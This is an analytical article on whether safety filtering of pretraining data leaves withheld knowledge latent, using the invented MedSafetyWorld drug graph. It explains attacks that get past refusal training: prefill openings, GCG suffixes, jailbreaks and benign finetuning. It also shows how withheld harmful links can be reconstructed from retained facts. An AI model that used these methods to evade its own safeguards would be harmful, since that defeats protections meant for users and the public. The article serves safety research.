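# Does safety-filtered pretraining leave unsafe knowledge latent? Tests in controlled synthetic worlds

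## What does it mean for filtered-out knowledge to remain latent?

Pretraining data filtering is a safety measure for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Before training begins, developers remove dangerous material, such as instructions for making biological weapons, from the training text, hoping that the finished model will lack that knowledge. Filtering may not achieve this, because harmless sentences can together imply a harmful one, and a model that learned the harmless ones might be able to infer it.

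Researchers can test the assumption in a synthetic world, a small invented domain where they define every fact and so know exactly which facts they withheld. In *Beyond Safe Data* (June 2026), Li, Tang and colleagues introduced MedSafetyWorld, a synthetic world of invented drugs and their effects, some of which are harmful. They removed every statement that leads from a harmful effect back to a drug that causes it, pretrained small models on the remaining text, and checked whether the models could name the drug anyway.

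### How a model learns to answer, and to refuse

Developers build a language model in stages, as the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes. Pretraining is the first and longest. Developers train the model to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, called the corpus, by adjusting the model's internal weights. This takes weeks or months for the largest models. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any passage but does not consistently answer questions.

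Supervised finetuning (SFT) comes after pretraining and uses far less data. The developer trains the base model on prompts paired with suitable responses, and the model learns to answer prompts. Some pairs match a dangerous request with a short refusal, such as "I can't help with that", and the model learns to decline similar requests.

Training a model to refuse leaves in place what it learned in pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that finetuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities, "creating the illusion that they have been modified". The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the same account as a reason for filtering. An outsider can get past the wrapper with a jailbreak, a prompt written to evade the refusal, or by finetuning the model a little further. O'Brien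 and colleagues report that several hundred steps of such finetuning, often fewer, consistently undo the existing defences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude more generally that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it.

Filtering acts earlier, on the pretraining data. If the dangerous knowledge never enters the base model, a jailbreak has nothing to uncover. Filtering usually relies on a classifier, a smaller model that scores documents for harmfulness. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe how Anthropic scored every document in a corpus for content on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and dropped those above a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues first ran a keyword search, which takes little compute, and sent only documents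 with several suspicious terms to the classifier. Rathi and Radford filter single tokens and keep the rest of the document.

Most leading developers now do some basic filtering, according to Rathi and Radford, and they combine it with refusal training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent example. The developers removed sexual content and personal data from the corpus, later trained a separate model on safety data, and left harm-specific filters for future work. In practice, then, the models that matter have had both filtering and refusal training. When such a model doesn't answer, it is hard to tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has learned to withhold it.

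### Four models that decline the same question

In MedSafetyWorld, a drug called vorprilidon diminishes mental clarity. If someone asks a model which drug has this effect and the model declines to answer, any of the following could be true of the model.

- It never learned the connection, and no amount of pressure will produce it.
- It learned the connection and refuses to give it, because SFT taught it to refuse questions of this sort.
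- It never met a statement that answers the question, but it did learn that vorprilidon leads to diminished mental clarity. It can turn that sentence round under some conditions, and does not do so when somebody asks plainly.
- It has no idea, but if a tester forces it to name a drug it will guess, and now and then the guess will be right.

Here, latent knowledge means knowledge that a model does not show under ordinary questioning but states correctly under some other test that does not supply the answer. It covers both a model that refuses to give the answer and one that can derive it. These cases can overlap, because a model might work out the answer during training, store it, and later refuse to give it. Li and colleagues refer to this sort of case when they write that generalization from safe data "can remain latent in the model's parameters".

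The condition about not supplying the answer matters because filtered models can still use information they are given. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models used dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. This is a real security problem, but it isn't evidence of what the models had stored.

Under this definition, neither ignorance nor guessing counts as latent knowledge. A single lucky guess looks the same as latent knowledge, so telling them apart requires comparing a model's success rate with the rate expected from chance. Chen and colleagues tested dangerous knowledge with four-option questions, on which random choice scores 25%. Their unfiltered model scored 33.7% and their filtered model 30.8%, so guessing could account for most of either model's correct answers. Filtering reduced the score above chance from 8.7 points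 to 5.8, the one-third reduction they report. Lucky guesses are much less likely on open questions with thousands of possible names as answers.

### Leakage and inference

If a filtered model has learned a fact that its developer tried to remove, it did so through either leakage or inference. Leakage means that the filter missed some text that stated the fact. Inference means that the filter caught every statement of the fact, but the model derived it from other text that implied it.

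Leakage can be so slight that a model seems to have learned something absent from its training data. Rathi and Radford recall the case of GPT-2, an early language model that was trained on English documents but still picked up some basic French. The documents contained enough scraps of French, such as a quoted saying in the middle of an English sentence, for the model to learn from them.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) is the clearest early demonstration of inference. Its motivation is the worry that a developer might redact every explicit statement of a hazardous fact and still leave implicit evidence of it, for example in descriptions of standard laboratory protocols. The researchers finetuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the distance between "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No document identified City 50337, but the finetuned model could identify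 it as Paris and say what people commonly eat there, without having the distances in the prompt or writing out any reasoning.

In a companion task, the model had to define 19 unnamed mathematical functions from examples of their outputs. To control for guessing, the researchers also asked about one function and scored the reply against the definition of another. A model that only produced plausible definitions would score as well on these mismatched questions as on matched ones, but GPT-3.5 scored much higher when its reply was compared with the definition of the function it was asked about.

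The paper shows that a language model can sometimes state a fact that no training document contains. But the researchers used narrow finetuning, with thousands of examples aimed at each hidden fact, and the models could draw on all the geography they had learned in pretraining. Performance was also unreliable, particularly for the smaller model on complex structures, and the paper leaves open how much the ability matters in practice.

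The developer's options depend on how the model acquired a fact. Leakage can be reduced with a filter that catches more harmful text. Such a filter doesn't prevent inference, because the model infers the fact from harmless text. The developer would have to delete some of that harmless and possibly useful text too, or accept that the model may hold the knowledge and work on how it behaves.

### Why web text cannot separate the two

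To show that a model inferred a fact, we must show that the fact did not leak into its training data, which nobody can do for a web corpus. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that modern pretraining sets contain hundreds of millions of documents or more. The keyword search in their own pipeline passed about 92% of pretraining documents without further checks, which was necessary to keep the filter's compute use manageable.

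A high classifier score doesn't rule out leakage either. Chen and colleagues' best classifier scored 0.96 out of 1 on a combined measure of how much harmful text it caught and how rarely it raised a false alarm, but they tested it on documents written by a language model. When they used it as a second stage in filtering an actual corpus, the resulting model did slightly better on the dangerous-knowledge questions than a model trained with no filtering. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. Rathi and Radford add that a model that learns efficiently may need only a few mislabelled examples, so leakage remains a possible explanation even when the classifier misses very little.

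*No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators still produced unsafe images when their training pools contained 0% unsafe images by the filter's count. The generators may have assembled these images from safe parts, but the filter may also have missed some unsafe training images, as the paper acknowledges. The researchers tried other definitions of the pool and got unsafe images from all of them. This makes it less likely that images missed by one labeller explain the whole result, but it doesn't show that any of the pools was free of unsafe images.

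"Unsafe" also has no agreed boundary, and searching the corpus more carefully would not supply one. Bengio and colleagues note that whether data counts as harmful depends on context, and Chen and colleagues treat it as an open question how far a filter can single out harmful information when so much of it has legitimate uses. For example, a package leaflet may warn patients that a drug can cause heart failure, but a poisoner could use the same warning to choose a drug. If a model later tells somebody how to induce heart failure, a strict reader will call this leakage, because the filter should have removed the leaflet. A more permissive reader will call it inference from a harmless text, even if the two agree on every fact about the corpus.

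Filtering out too much also makes results hard to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much so that they would miss as little harmful text as possible, and their stricter filter discarded more than 8% of pretraining documents. A filter that broad probably removes many of the harmless premises along with the harmful statements. If the model then fails a test of dangerous knowledge, that is good for its developer, but it doesn't show whether the model was unable to draw the inference or lacked the premises for it.

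### What an invented world fixes, and what it costs

In a synthetic world, the researchers first write a list of facts and then generate the text from it. They know which fact each sentence expresses and in which direction, so they can delete all the sentences of one kind and be certain that none remains. They also know which premises they left in. They define "unsafe" themselves. In MedSafetyWorld, a statement is harmful if and only if it goes from a harmful effect to a drug that causes it.

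Invented names also ensure that a model hasn't already learned the answer from other text. The label "City 50337" served the same purpose in *Connecting the Dots* because no web page could have linked it to the real city, but GPT-3.5 still had background knowledge of unknown extent. Li and colleagues trained their MedSafetyWorld models from scratch only on generated text, so anything these models output about vorprilidon comes from sentences that the researchers can list.

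MedSafetyWorld is less realistic than a web corpus, and it is not obvious whether this raises or lowers the measured rate of inference. Its drug names are invented, and its drugs are assigned effects at random. In real pharmacology, related compounds tend to act alike, and a chemist can often predict what an unfamiliar one will do, so a real corpus may offer many more ways to infer a missing fact. On the other hand, the synthetic text is unnaturally clean. It repeats the same fact in hundreds of different wordings, and the missing statement is only a step or two of inference from the ones that remain, whereas dangerous knowledge in the real world often consists of long procedures full of practical detail. A success rate from MedSafetyWorld is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for a model trained on the web, but the test can establish whether inference happens at all when leakage is impossible.

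The stipulated definition keeps the experiment clean because it avoids the argument about package leaflets. But a reader who thinks that "this drug causes heart failure" is already dangerous text will not accept that the training data were safe.

The question is whether a model can still state the content of harmful statements after supervised finetuning, if a developer has removed every such statement from the pretraining text and nothing leaks. Stating it means giving the correct name more often than chance; a model that stops refusing but gives nonsense answers does not count. The finetuning data must not supply the answer either, and in MedSafetyWorld it does not, because it pairs every harmful question with a refusal. The test comes after finetuning because people use finetuned models, and because a base model may fail a question only for lack of practice at answering. But finetuning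 also teaches the model to refuse the questions that researchers most want to ask, so asking them directly is not enough to test for the knowledge.

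## How does a synthetic world define exactly what was withheld?

MedSafetyWorld begins as a graph whose points represent invented drugs, called compounds, and their effects on the body, called outcomes. An arrow from a compound to an outcome, called an edge, means that the compound causes the outcome. Li and colleagues generate the training text from this graph. To withhold a fact, they leave out every sentence that expresses a given edge in a given direction.

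The synthetic worlds use two kinds of graph. In the single-hop task, compounds lead directly to outcomes. In the two-hop task, they act through mediators, which are intermediate bodily changes such as "limbic aberrant airway sensitivity". The model has to do something different in each task to recover what is missing, so the two are not just an easy and a hard version of the same experiment.

### Drawing the single-hop graph

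The single-hop graph has 10,000 compounds and 1,500 outcomes. Compound names consist of drug-like fragments strung together, such as carvoraidon and fluloririn. Outcome names pair a modifier with a symptom or a bodily process, as in "recurring light sensitivity". A program then draws the edges at random:

1. It gives each compound one edge to a random outcome, which makes 10,000 edges.
2. It connects any outcome that still has no edge to a random compound. With these sizes, only about two outcomes should need this.
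3. It adds random edges until there are 20,000, and never repeats a combination of compound and outcome.
4. It picks 6,000 different pairs of compounds and assigns each pair a random outcome. Such a pair edge means that the two compounds cause the outcome together.

On average, a compound causes two outcomes by itself, and an outcome has about 13 compounds that cause it alone and four pairs that cause it jointly. So the question "which drug causes this?" usually has many correct answers.

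The edges are random, so a compound's effect is unrelated to the fragments of its name and to the effects of other compounds. The outcome of a pair is also unrelated to what its two members do separately.

The program also marks some outcomes as unsafe, again at random. Most of the unsafe outcomes that Li and colleagues give as samples sound unpleasant, such as "acute appetite loss" and "intermittent chills", but one is "increased glucose regulation", which few people would consider an injury. The experiment would run the same way if other outcomes were labeled unsafe.

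The paper does not report what fraction of outcomes is labeled unsafe, so the number of withheld facts is unknown. About 2,000 single edges and 600 pair edges would lead to unsafe outcomes if the fraction were a tenth, and about 10,000 and 3,000 if it were a half. The fraction also determines how much text a broad filter has to delete.

### Turning edges into sentences

Templates, which are ready-made passages with gaps for the names, turn the edges into text. An edge can produce three types of passage.

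A forward passage goes from the compound to the outcome. The program writes one for every edge in each of 1,400 templates, which makes 28 million passages from the single edges and 8.4 million from the pair edges. One sample is a numbered drug report that lists glynervoxil as the agent and acute appetite loss as the observed outcome, and adds that three laboratories replicated the finding. Another template might state the same fact as a glossary entry.

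A reverse passage goes from the outcome to the compound. In one sample, "enhanced decision accuracy" can be traced to normorainol. The program draws on a pool of 1,400 reverse templates until it has about three reverse passages for every ten forward ones. According to the appendix, it generates reverse passages only for safe outcomes.

The remaining type is the co-occurrence passage, which names a compound and its outcome together without claiming that one causes the other. The single-hop text has four of these for every ten forward passages about single edges and eight for every ten about pairs. The two-hop text has none. The appendix does not restrict them to safe outcomes, so they can still name an unsafe outcome alongside a compound that causes it after the reverse passages are removed. Whether this reveals the answer depends on how models learn from such pairings.

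By these figures, the single-hop text contains about 65 million passages. Li and colleagues report that it has 2.6 billion tokens. That is about 40 tokens per passage, which fits the short samples they print. The two-hop text has 2.5 billion tokens.

The model trained on this text has 135 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It has 30 layers and uses the architecture of SmolLM2, a family of small language models. Training starts from scratch and makes one pass through the text. The same researchers also trained larger models, with 1.7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of web text.

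### Which statements count as harmful

Two directions and two labels give four categories of statement:

- Forward-safe: bendrexexil leads to enhanced sensory integration.
- Forward-unsafe: vorprilidon leads to diminished mental clarity.
- Reverse-safe: enhanced sensory integration can be traced to bendrexexil.
- Reverse-unsafe: diminished mental clarity can be traced to vorprilidon.

Li and colleagues count only the reverse-unsafe category as harmful. They treat forward-unsafe statements as useful knowledge and include answers to forward-unsafe questions when they measure a model's general capability. Their finetuning data also contains a question about the main outcome linked to vorprilidon, with diminished mental clarity as the target answer.

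There is a reasonable case for drawing the line there. Someone who asks what a drug does usually has the drug in mind already, and a truthful answer may stop them from taking it, but someone who asks for a drug with a harmful effect may want to cause that effect. The refusals in the finetuning data are worded as if the user has this purpose, since the model learns to decline "guidance on causing dangerous physiological effects".

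But the direction of a question doesn't reliably show its purpose. A doctor whose patient has an unexplained symptom needs to reason from the symptom to the drug. The reverse-unsafe passage that Li and colleagues print as a sample of pretraining text is a clinical case report in which a workup traces a patient's condition to two compounds. Most people would call it a diagnosis if it came from a real hospital.

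A more serious problem is that anyone who has a list of drugs and their effects can reverse it. A reader of the filtered text can search for "diminished mental clarity" and collect the 13 or so compounds that appear beside it. Someone who has only the model can do nearly the same by asking what each compound does, which the model is trained to answer. If they know the compounds' names and try them in random order, they should need about 700 questions on average to find one that causes a given outcome, or more if the model names only one of a compound's several effects. A short program could ask that many in minutes. Withholding the reverse statements therefore makes the information less convenient to get but doesn't make it inaccessible.

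Marginal risk, the extra risk that a technology adds to what people can already do without it, doesn't distinguish the forward statements from the reverse ones. If the forward statements add little danger because the same facts are already on public, easily searched package leaflets, then the reverse statements also add little, since they only save the reader the search. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) provides a framework for assessing the marginal risk of models whose weights anyone can download. It also reports that existing research was too thin to characterise this risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. An invented world can't fill this gap, because it has no package leaflets and no people who might use the facts to poison someone.

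As with the package leaflet, readers who draw the boundary differently will disagree about whether a positive result counts as inference from safe text. They can still agree that if a model names vorprilidon when asked what diminishes mental clarity, it has produced a statement that its training text did not contain.

### A small world under four conditions

Li and colleagues compare four training conditions that differ only in the data. Baseline keeps all the text. Filtering drops the reverse-unsafe text. Filtering-plus drops all text with unsafe outcomes, and Rewrite rewords the reverse-unsafe text as a warning.

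A world with three compounds is enough to show the differences. Suppose vorprilidon and carvoraidon both cause diminished mental clarity, which is unsafe, and bendrexexil causes enhanced sensory integration, which is safe. If each edge gets one simplified sentence of each type, the corpus has nine sentences.

| Sentence | Category | Baseline | Filtering | Filtering-plus | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
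| Vorprilidon leads to diminished mental clarity. | Forward-unsafe | Kept | Kept | Dropped | Kept |
| Carvoraidon leads to diminished mental clarity. | Forward-unsafe | Kept | Kept | Dropped | Kept |
| Bendrexexil leads to enhanced sensory integration. | Forward-safe | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Diminished mental clarity can be traced to vorprilidon. | Reverse-unsafe | Kept | Dropped | Dropped | Reworded |
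| Diminished mental clarity can be traced to carvoraidon. | Reverse-unsafe | Kept | Dropped | Dropped | Reworded |
| Enhanced sensory integration can be traced to bendrexexil. | Reverse-safe | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| The file mentions vorprilidon and diminished mental clarity. | Co-occurrence, unsafe outcome | Kept | Kept | Dropped | Kept |
| The file mentions carvoraidon and diminished mental clarity. | Co-occurrence, unsafe outcome | Kept | Kept | Dropped | Kept |
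| The file mentions bendrexexil and enhanced sensory integration. | Co-occurrence, safe outcome | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

Filtering removes two sentences, but a person could reconstruct both from the remaining seven. The bendrexexil sentences show that a fact can be stated in either direction, and the forward-unsafe sentences contain the facts to reverse.

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) represents each fact as a triple, such as (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross), which gives a precise way to describe what was withheld. The paper is about unlearning, the removal of facts from a model that has already learned them.

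 A set of facts is deductively closed under some rules if the rules yield no fact that the set lacks. The rule that matters here is:

(*x*, causes, *y*) implies (*y*, is caused by, *x*).

The small world has three edges and therefore six causal facts, three in each direction. Co-occurrence sentences assert no cause, so they add none. Baseline contains all six facts, which form a closed set, meaning that the rule adds no new facts. Filtering leaves four facts, and the two withheld facts can be derived from them using the rule, so the set is not closed. Filtering-plus leaves only the two facts about bendrexexil, which form a closed set, so none of the withheld facts can be derived.

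Closure describes what a perfect reasoner could infer from the text. A neural network might not apply the rule, no matter how many examples the text contains, so the experiment has to test whether it does.

Filtering-plus works as a control because its training data never links the words "diminished mental clarity" to any compound. The model therefore has nothing to invert, and any correct answers it gives should be guesses. It also can't warn anyone about vorprilidon, and it will score lower on the capability measure, which includes forward-unsafe questions whose answers the filter removed.

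Developers face a similar choice with real text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge of biology out of a model trained on Wikipedia. Their weak filter removed only articles classified as biology, while the strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. Like Filtering-plus, the strict filter removed related text that might support the unwanted knowledge. But nobody has a list of what the chemistry articles imply about biology, so the researchers could not work out in advance which deletions were necessary.

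Shilov and colleagues also used a controlled set-up, in which they tried to remove one language from a model trained on bilingual children's stories. They studied what happens when some of the unwanted text is mislabelled, which is a problem of leakage rather than inference.

Rewrite is harder to interpret than Filtering because a warning can repeat the fact it warns about. The sentence that traces diminished mental clarity to vorprilidon might become "Avoid vorprilidon, which can diminish mental clarity". This is a forward statement, from the compound to the outcome, and the model already has plenty of those. The sentence might also become "Diminished mental clarity is a dangerous reaction, so never use vorprilidon to bring it on", which still leads from the outcome to the compound, so the developer has changed the tone without withholding anything.

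Rewrite has a counterpart in real pretraining. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter language model rewrite harmful web text to explain the risks, producing a dataset of more than 100 billion tokens. They wanted to keep the essential facts while making each sentence safe to read in isolation. Keeping the facts suits a developer who wants a well-informed model, but it makes Rewrite a weak test of whether a model can infer something it was never told.

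Li and colleagues do not explain how they generated the reverse-unsafe passages for Baseline or how many there were. Baseline is supposed to contain this text, which Filtering drops, and the paper prints a sample of it. But the appendix describes generating reverse passages only for safe outcomes, and the table of settings gives quantities only for those. The omission matters little for the claim that Filtering contains no reverse-unsafe text, but it matters more for comparing the two conditions, because a reader can't tell how much training on the harmful answers Baseline included.

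### What the two-hop world withholds

The two-hop graph has 10,000 compounds, 8,500 mediators and 1,500 outcomes. Each compound leads to one mediator. The program first gives each mediator one compound and distributes the remaining 1,500 at random, so most mediators have a single cause. It then picks 10,000 pairs of mediators and connects each pair to an outcome, so that every outcome has at least one pair.

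In a full chain, compound *a*₁ produces mediator *b*₁, compound *a*₂ produces mediator *b*₂, and the two mediators together produce outcome *c*. The program lists every chain that the edges allow, which should be about 13,800 with these sizes, or roughly nine per outcome.

For a chain with an unsafe outcome, the appendix describes the following text:

- Each compound and its mediator, in both directions.
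- The pair of compounds and the pair of mediators, in both directions.
- The pair of mediators and the outcome, in both directions.
- The full chain in the forward direction only.

Filtering removes only passages that trace the full chain in reverse. One example is the case report mentioned above, which traces increased glucose regulation to a pair of mediators and then traces the mediators to carmoraafin and serpriloxil. According to the appendix, the model is still trained on passages that trace increased glucose regulation to the two mediators, and on others that trace the mediators to the two compounds. Combined, these passages give the content of the removed report.

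In the single-hop task, the model has to reverse a statement, because no passage leads from the unsafe outcome to a cause. In the two-hop task, it can combine two statements without reversing either. A model might be good at combining statements but bad at reversing them, so a high score on one task would be weak evidence about the other.

The two-hop design also makes the boundary of "harmful" harder to defend. A passage that leads from an unsafe outcome to the mediators behind it already runs in the direction the researchers consider dangerous. It stays in the text because it doesn't name a compound, although a person who wanted the compounds would need just one more lookup.

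The text may not contain those passages. In the table of settings, the rows for reverse text are labeled "safe" for both tasks, which could mean that the program wrote no passages from unsafe outcomes back to their mediators. But the appendix applies that condition only to full chains, and the row names may simply come from the single-hop task. If the program wrote no such passages, the model would have to reverse a link as well as join two, which would make the two-hop task a harder version of the single-hop one.

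Making the answer underivable is also more complicated with two hops. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* shows that different minimal sets of deletions can each make the same fact underivable, and this applies here. A developer must always remove the forward statement of the full chain, because a reader could invert it. They can then remove either the link between the mediators and the unsafe outcome or the links between the compounds and the mediators. Removing the compound links does more damage, because a mediator belongs to more than two mediator pairs on average and some of those pairs may lead to safe outcomes. Filtering-plus removes the link to the outcome, so the model can still learn which compounds produce which mediators.

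## How is withheld knowledge measured after supervised finetuning?

After pretraining, Li and colleagues finetune each MedSafetyWorld model to answer harmless questions and refuse harmful ones. They then test whether it can still name a compound that causes an unsafe outcome. The model will usually refuse a direct question, so they use two indirect tests. In the prefill test, they fix the beginning of the model's reply, and in the benign finetuning test, they train the model further on harmless data before asking again. For each test they report the attack success rate (ASR), which in MedSafetyWorld is the share of harmful questions the model answers correctly.

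### What the finetuning set teaches

Li and colleagues build the SFT set from the same graph as the pretraining text. In the single-hop task, it has 20,000 samples, all about single compounds rather than pairs. Each edge they use becomes a forward question, such as one asking for the main outcome linked to vorprilidon. With probability 0.5, the edge also becomes a reverse question, so about a third of the questions should be reverse questions. When the outcome is safe, the target answer names the compound. For example, the model learns to answer bendrexexil when asked for a link whose effect is enhanced sensory integration. When the outcome is unsafe, the target answer is a refusal.

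The model trains on this set twice. The two-hop set has 6,000 samples about full chains, and the model trains on it three times. The table of settings lists an "unsafe data refuse ratio" of 0.1, which probably means refusals make up a tenth of the set, or about 2,000 samples in the single-hop task.

Finetuning on reverse questions about safe outcomes complicates the measurement. Suppose a model learns during pretraining that vorprilidon leads to diminished mental clarity, but can't name the compound when asked what causes that outcome. SFT then trains it on thousands of questions that give an outcome and ask for the compound, which may teach it to answer in that direction. If it later names vorprilidon, it is combining a fact from pretraining with a skill from finetuning. The skill may not be entirely new, since the filtered text still contains reverse statements about safe outcomes, but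 the published tests don't show how much each stage contributes.

A developer may not care whether the knowledge was already latent when pretraining ended or was learned during finetuning, since the finetuned model gives the answer either way. The distinction matters for the narrower claim that pretraining left the knowledge latent.

In the two-hop task, the SFT set may also teach the model to write out its intermediate steps. The example forward answer that Li and colleagues give names the two mediators that a pair of drugs produces, then the outcome. If the reverse answers follow the same pattern, a finetuned model can write down the mediators before it names the compounds. A correct answer would then be weak evidence that the model can combine the two links without writing out the mediators.

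### Asking plainly

Li and colleagues hold out 500 questions from each of the four categories. They use the 1,500 questions from the three harmless categories to measure general capability, and the 500 reverse-unsafe questions for the safety tests.

The three measures that Li and colleagues describe for MedSafetyWorld are general capability, the prefill rate and the rate after benign finetuning. They don't describe a separate rate for the obvious test, which is to ask those 500 questions plainly. This is a gap because knowledge is latent only if the model doesn't show it under ordinary questioning.

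Refusal training may not be enough to make a model refuse unsafe requests in MedSafetyWorld. Li and colleagues' web-trained models refused nearly all plainly harmful requests, but they could recognise a request about, say, computer viruses by its meaning. MedSafetyWorld's unsafe outcomes are random, so nothing in the words "intermittent chills" marks the outcome as one to refuse. The model has to learn to refuse it either from a refusal about the same outcome in the SFT set or from some trace in the pretraining text, such as the lack of any reverse statement about that outcome.

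If neither is enough, the model may answer some of the held-out harmful questions without a prefill. Part of the prefill rate could then come from answers the model would have given anyway. Those answers would still show that the model had recovered withheld facts, but the facts would not have been latent.

### Fixing the first word of the reply

Each token a language model writes depends on the tokens before it. The printed refusal in the SFT set starts with "I'm unable". If a tester makes the reply start with "The", the model can no longer open with that sentence and may continue with "compound behind diminished mental clarity is". The most likely next token may then be the start of a drug name. Li and colleagues cite earlier evidence that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, which would explain why such a small intervention can work.

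Li and colleagues try two openings, the word "The" and a tag that reads "Safe". The tag imitates the verdicts in Safety Reflection Pretraining (SRP), a training method they propose in the same paper. SRP inserts short verdicts into the pretraining text at regular intervals, each judging the safety of the preceding passage. For a model trained without such verdicts, the tag is just an unusual way to begin a sentence. Li and colleagues put all the harmful questions to the model with each opening and report the higher of the two rates, which can differ widely.

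Taking the higher of the two openings' rates slightly overestimates the true rate. With 500 questions and a true rate of 30%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points. If both openings had that true rate, the higher of two independent measurements would exceed it by about 1 point on average, which is too little to matter for a rate in the tens of percent.

Neither opening contains any part of a drug name, so the test doesn't supply the answer. The prefill test that Li and colleagues use on their web-trained models, however, may give away some content, because it supplies the first 20 characters of a harmful reply.

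The prefill test is more likely to understate a model's knowledge than to overstate it. A model can begin with "The" and still refuse, for example by continuing "information you ask for could cause harm". It may also answer badly after a forced opening because it was finetuned on a different one. The printed answer to a safe reverse question begins "A compound-outcome link is", which is neither of the openings in the test. An attacker could try hundreds of other openings. The prefill rate is therefore best read as a lower bound on what the finetuned model can recover, and a low rate is only weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

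### Finetuning again on harmless data

For the benign finetuning test, Li and colleagues train the finished model on 5,000 harmless samples for three epochs (passes through the data), then ask the harmful questions again. The test imitates a company letting customers finetune its model on their own data, which may weaken the model's refusals by accident.

With 64 samples per batch, this training comes to about 230 weight updates, which is substantial for this experiment, since the original single-hop SFT took about 310 at the same peak learning rate. Li and colleagues ran the test only on the single-hop task because they found the two-hop version too unstable.

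Two appendices give incompatible descriptions of the harmless data. One calls it safe reverse-direction data, which would consist of questions that lead from a safe outcome to its compound. The other describes forward examples that lead from a pair of compounds to their joint outcome, restricted to pairs absent from the SFT data. The single-hop SFT set contains no pairs, so any pair would meet that restriction.

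If the data runs in reverse, the model gets up to 5,000 more samples of the exact skill that the harmful questions require, this time all with answers and no refusals. A higher success rate afterwards could come from weaker refusals, better reversal, or both. The test would also be less informative about ordinary customers, few of whom would finetune a model on looking up drugs by their effects.

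Forward examples about pairs give no practice at reversal, so a rise in correct answers would be better evidence that the model had the knowledge and the refusals were suppressing it. They are also closer to the benign finetuning test by Li and colleagues, who finetuned web-trained models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. However, the appendix doesn't limit the pairs to safe outcomes, so the model might see the names of unsafe outcomes again, next to compounds that help cause them. This should help little with the harmful questions, because the graph assigns single and joint causes independently.

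### Counting correct names instead of missing refusals

A common way to score a safety test is to search each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count every reply without one as a successful attack. This measures whether the model refused, which can differ widely from whether it produced harmful content. Li and colleagues found such a gap in web-trained models when they attacked their standard model with GCG, a method that searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt so that the model stops refusing. On one benchmark, nearly 90% of the replies contained no refusal, but a second language model, acting as judge, found harmful compliance in only about 20%. Li and colleagues explain that small models often produce unrelated or incoherent text instead. The phrase search can also miss harmful content when a reply starts with an apology and then provides it.

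A judge may call a reply harmful even if it contains no knowledge. In one version of the paper, the judge's instructions count vague replies and mere expressions of willingness as harmful. Li and colleagues finetuned a model on harmful data and then asked it for a tutorial on making a computer virus. Its reply, which advised the user to "write a programming language", showed willingness to help but no knowledge of how to make a virus.

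In MedSafetyWorld, a program checks whether the reply contains the correct answer, so nonsense scores zero. Interpreting a model's score then requires knowing how often it would be correct by luck.

On average, 13.3 of the 10,000 compounds can each cause a given outcome alone. If any true cause counts as correct, a random guess is right about 0.13% of the time. If only the compound Li and colleagues used to build the question counts, a random guess is right 0.01% of the time. They do not state which rule they apply.

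Li and colleagues report general capability scores above 70%, which suggests that they count any true cause as correct. If only the program's chosen answer counted, even a model with perfect knowledge would have to guess which of the true answers that was. On questions drawn at random from the edges, it would be right 50% of the time in the forward direction (10,000 compounds divided by 20,000 edges) and 7.5% of the time in reverse (1,500 outcomes divided by 20,000 edges). Scores above 70% would then be possible only if the held-out questions were rewordings of questions in the SFT set, where the model could have memorised the chosen answers.

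A model could also beat random guessing by always naming the compound that causes the most outcomes. With this many random edges, that compound should cause about eight outcomes, so the advantage would be too small to matter.

| Way of guessing | Chance per question | Expected correct answers in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Random compound, only one cause counts | 0.01% | 0.05 |
| Random compound, any cause counts | 0.13% | 0.7 |
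| Always the best-connected compound, any cause counts | 0.5% | 2.7 |
| Random pair of compounds in the two-hop task, any causing pair counts | 0.00002% | 0.0001 |

If a model picks names at random and any true cause counts, the probability of five or more correct answers in 500 is below one in a thousand, so a success rate of even a few percent would be hard to explain as luck. This calculation assumes one name per reply. If a model listed ten names and the program accepted any correct one, each reply's chance of being marked correct would be about ten times as high, though the SFT set trains the model to give short answers. The control condition, filtering-plus, provides a check that doesn't depend on these assumptions.

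Open questions have another advantage over multiple-choice ones. If the options included vorprilidon, the model could pick the right one by recalling what each compound does. This would require only the forward facts, which Filtering leaves in the text, and the model would not have to reverse any of them.

### Borrowing tests from research on unlearning

When a model stops stating a fact, unlearning researchers similarly want to know whether the fact is gone or merely hard to elicit. Their methods could supplement the prefill and benign finetuning tests, although most of these methods assume that the model was once trained on the fact.

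Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained a model on some of the facts it was supposed to have forgotten and tested it on others. They used three unlearning methods on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. One set of facts covered major twentieth-century events and their years. They divided each set into five parts of 157 questions, retrained the model on four parts and tested it on the fifth. The year of one event is almost no help in working out the year of another, so retraining shouldn't teach the model the answers in the fifth part, but it can undo a general tendency to withhold them.

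For knowledge acquired in pretraining, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining, so most of the supposedly forgotten facts were still there. Deeb and Roger also checked that retraining alone couldn't produce such scores. They invented random birthdays for random names and retrained a model that had never seen any of them. Its best score on the untaught birthdays was 31.2%. Chance is 25% on four-option questions, and picking the best of several runs raises the score.

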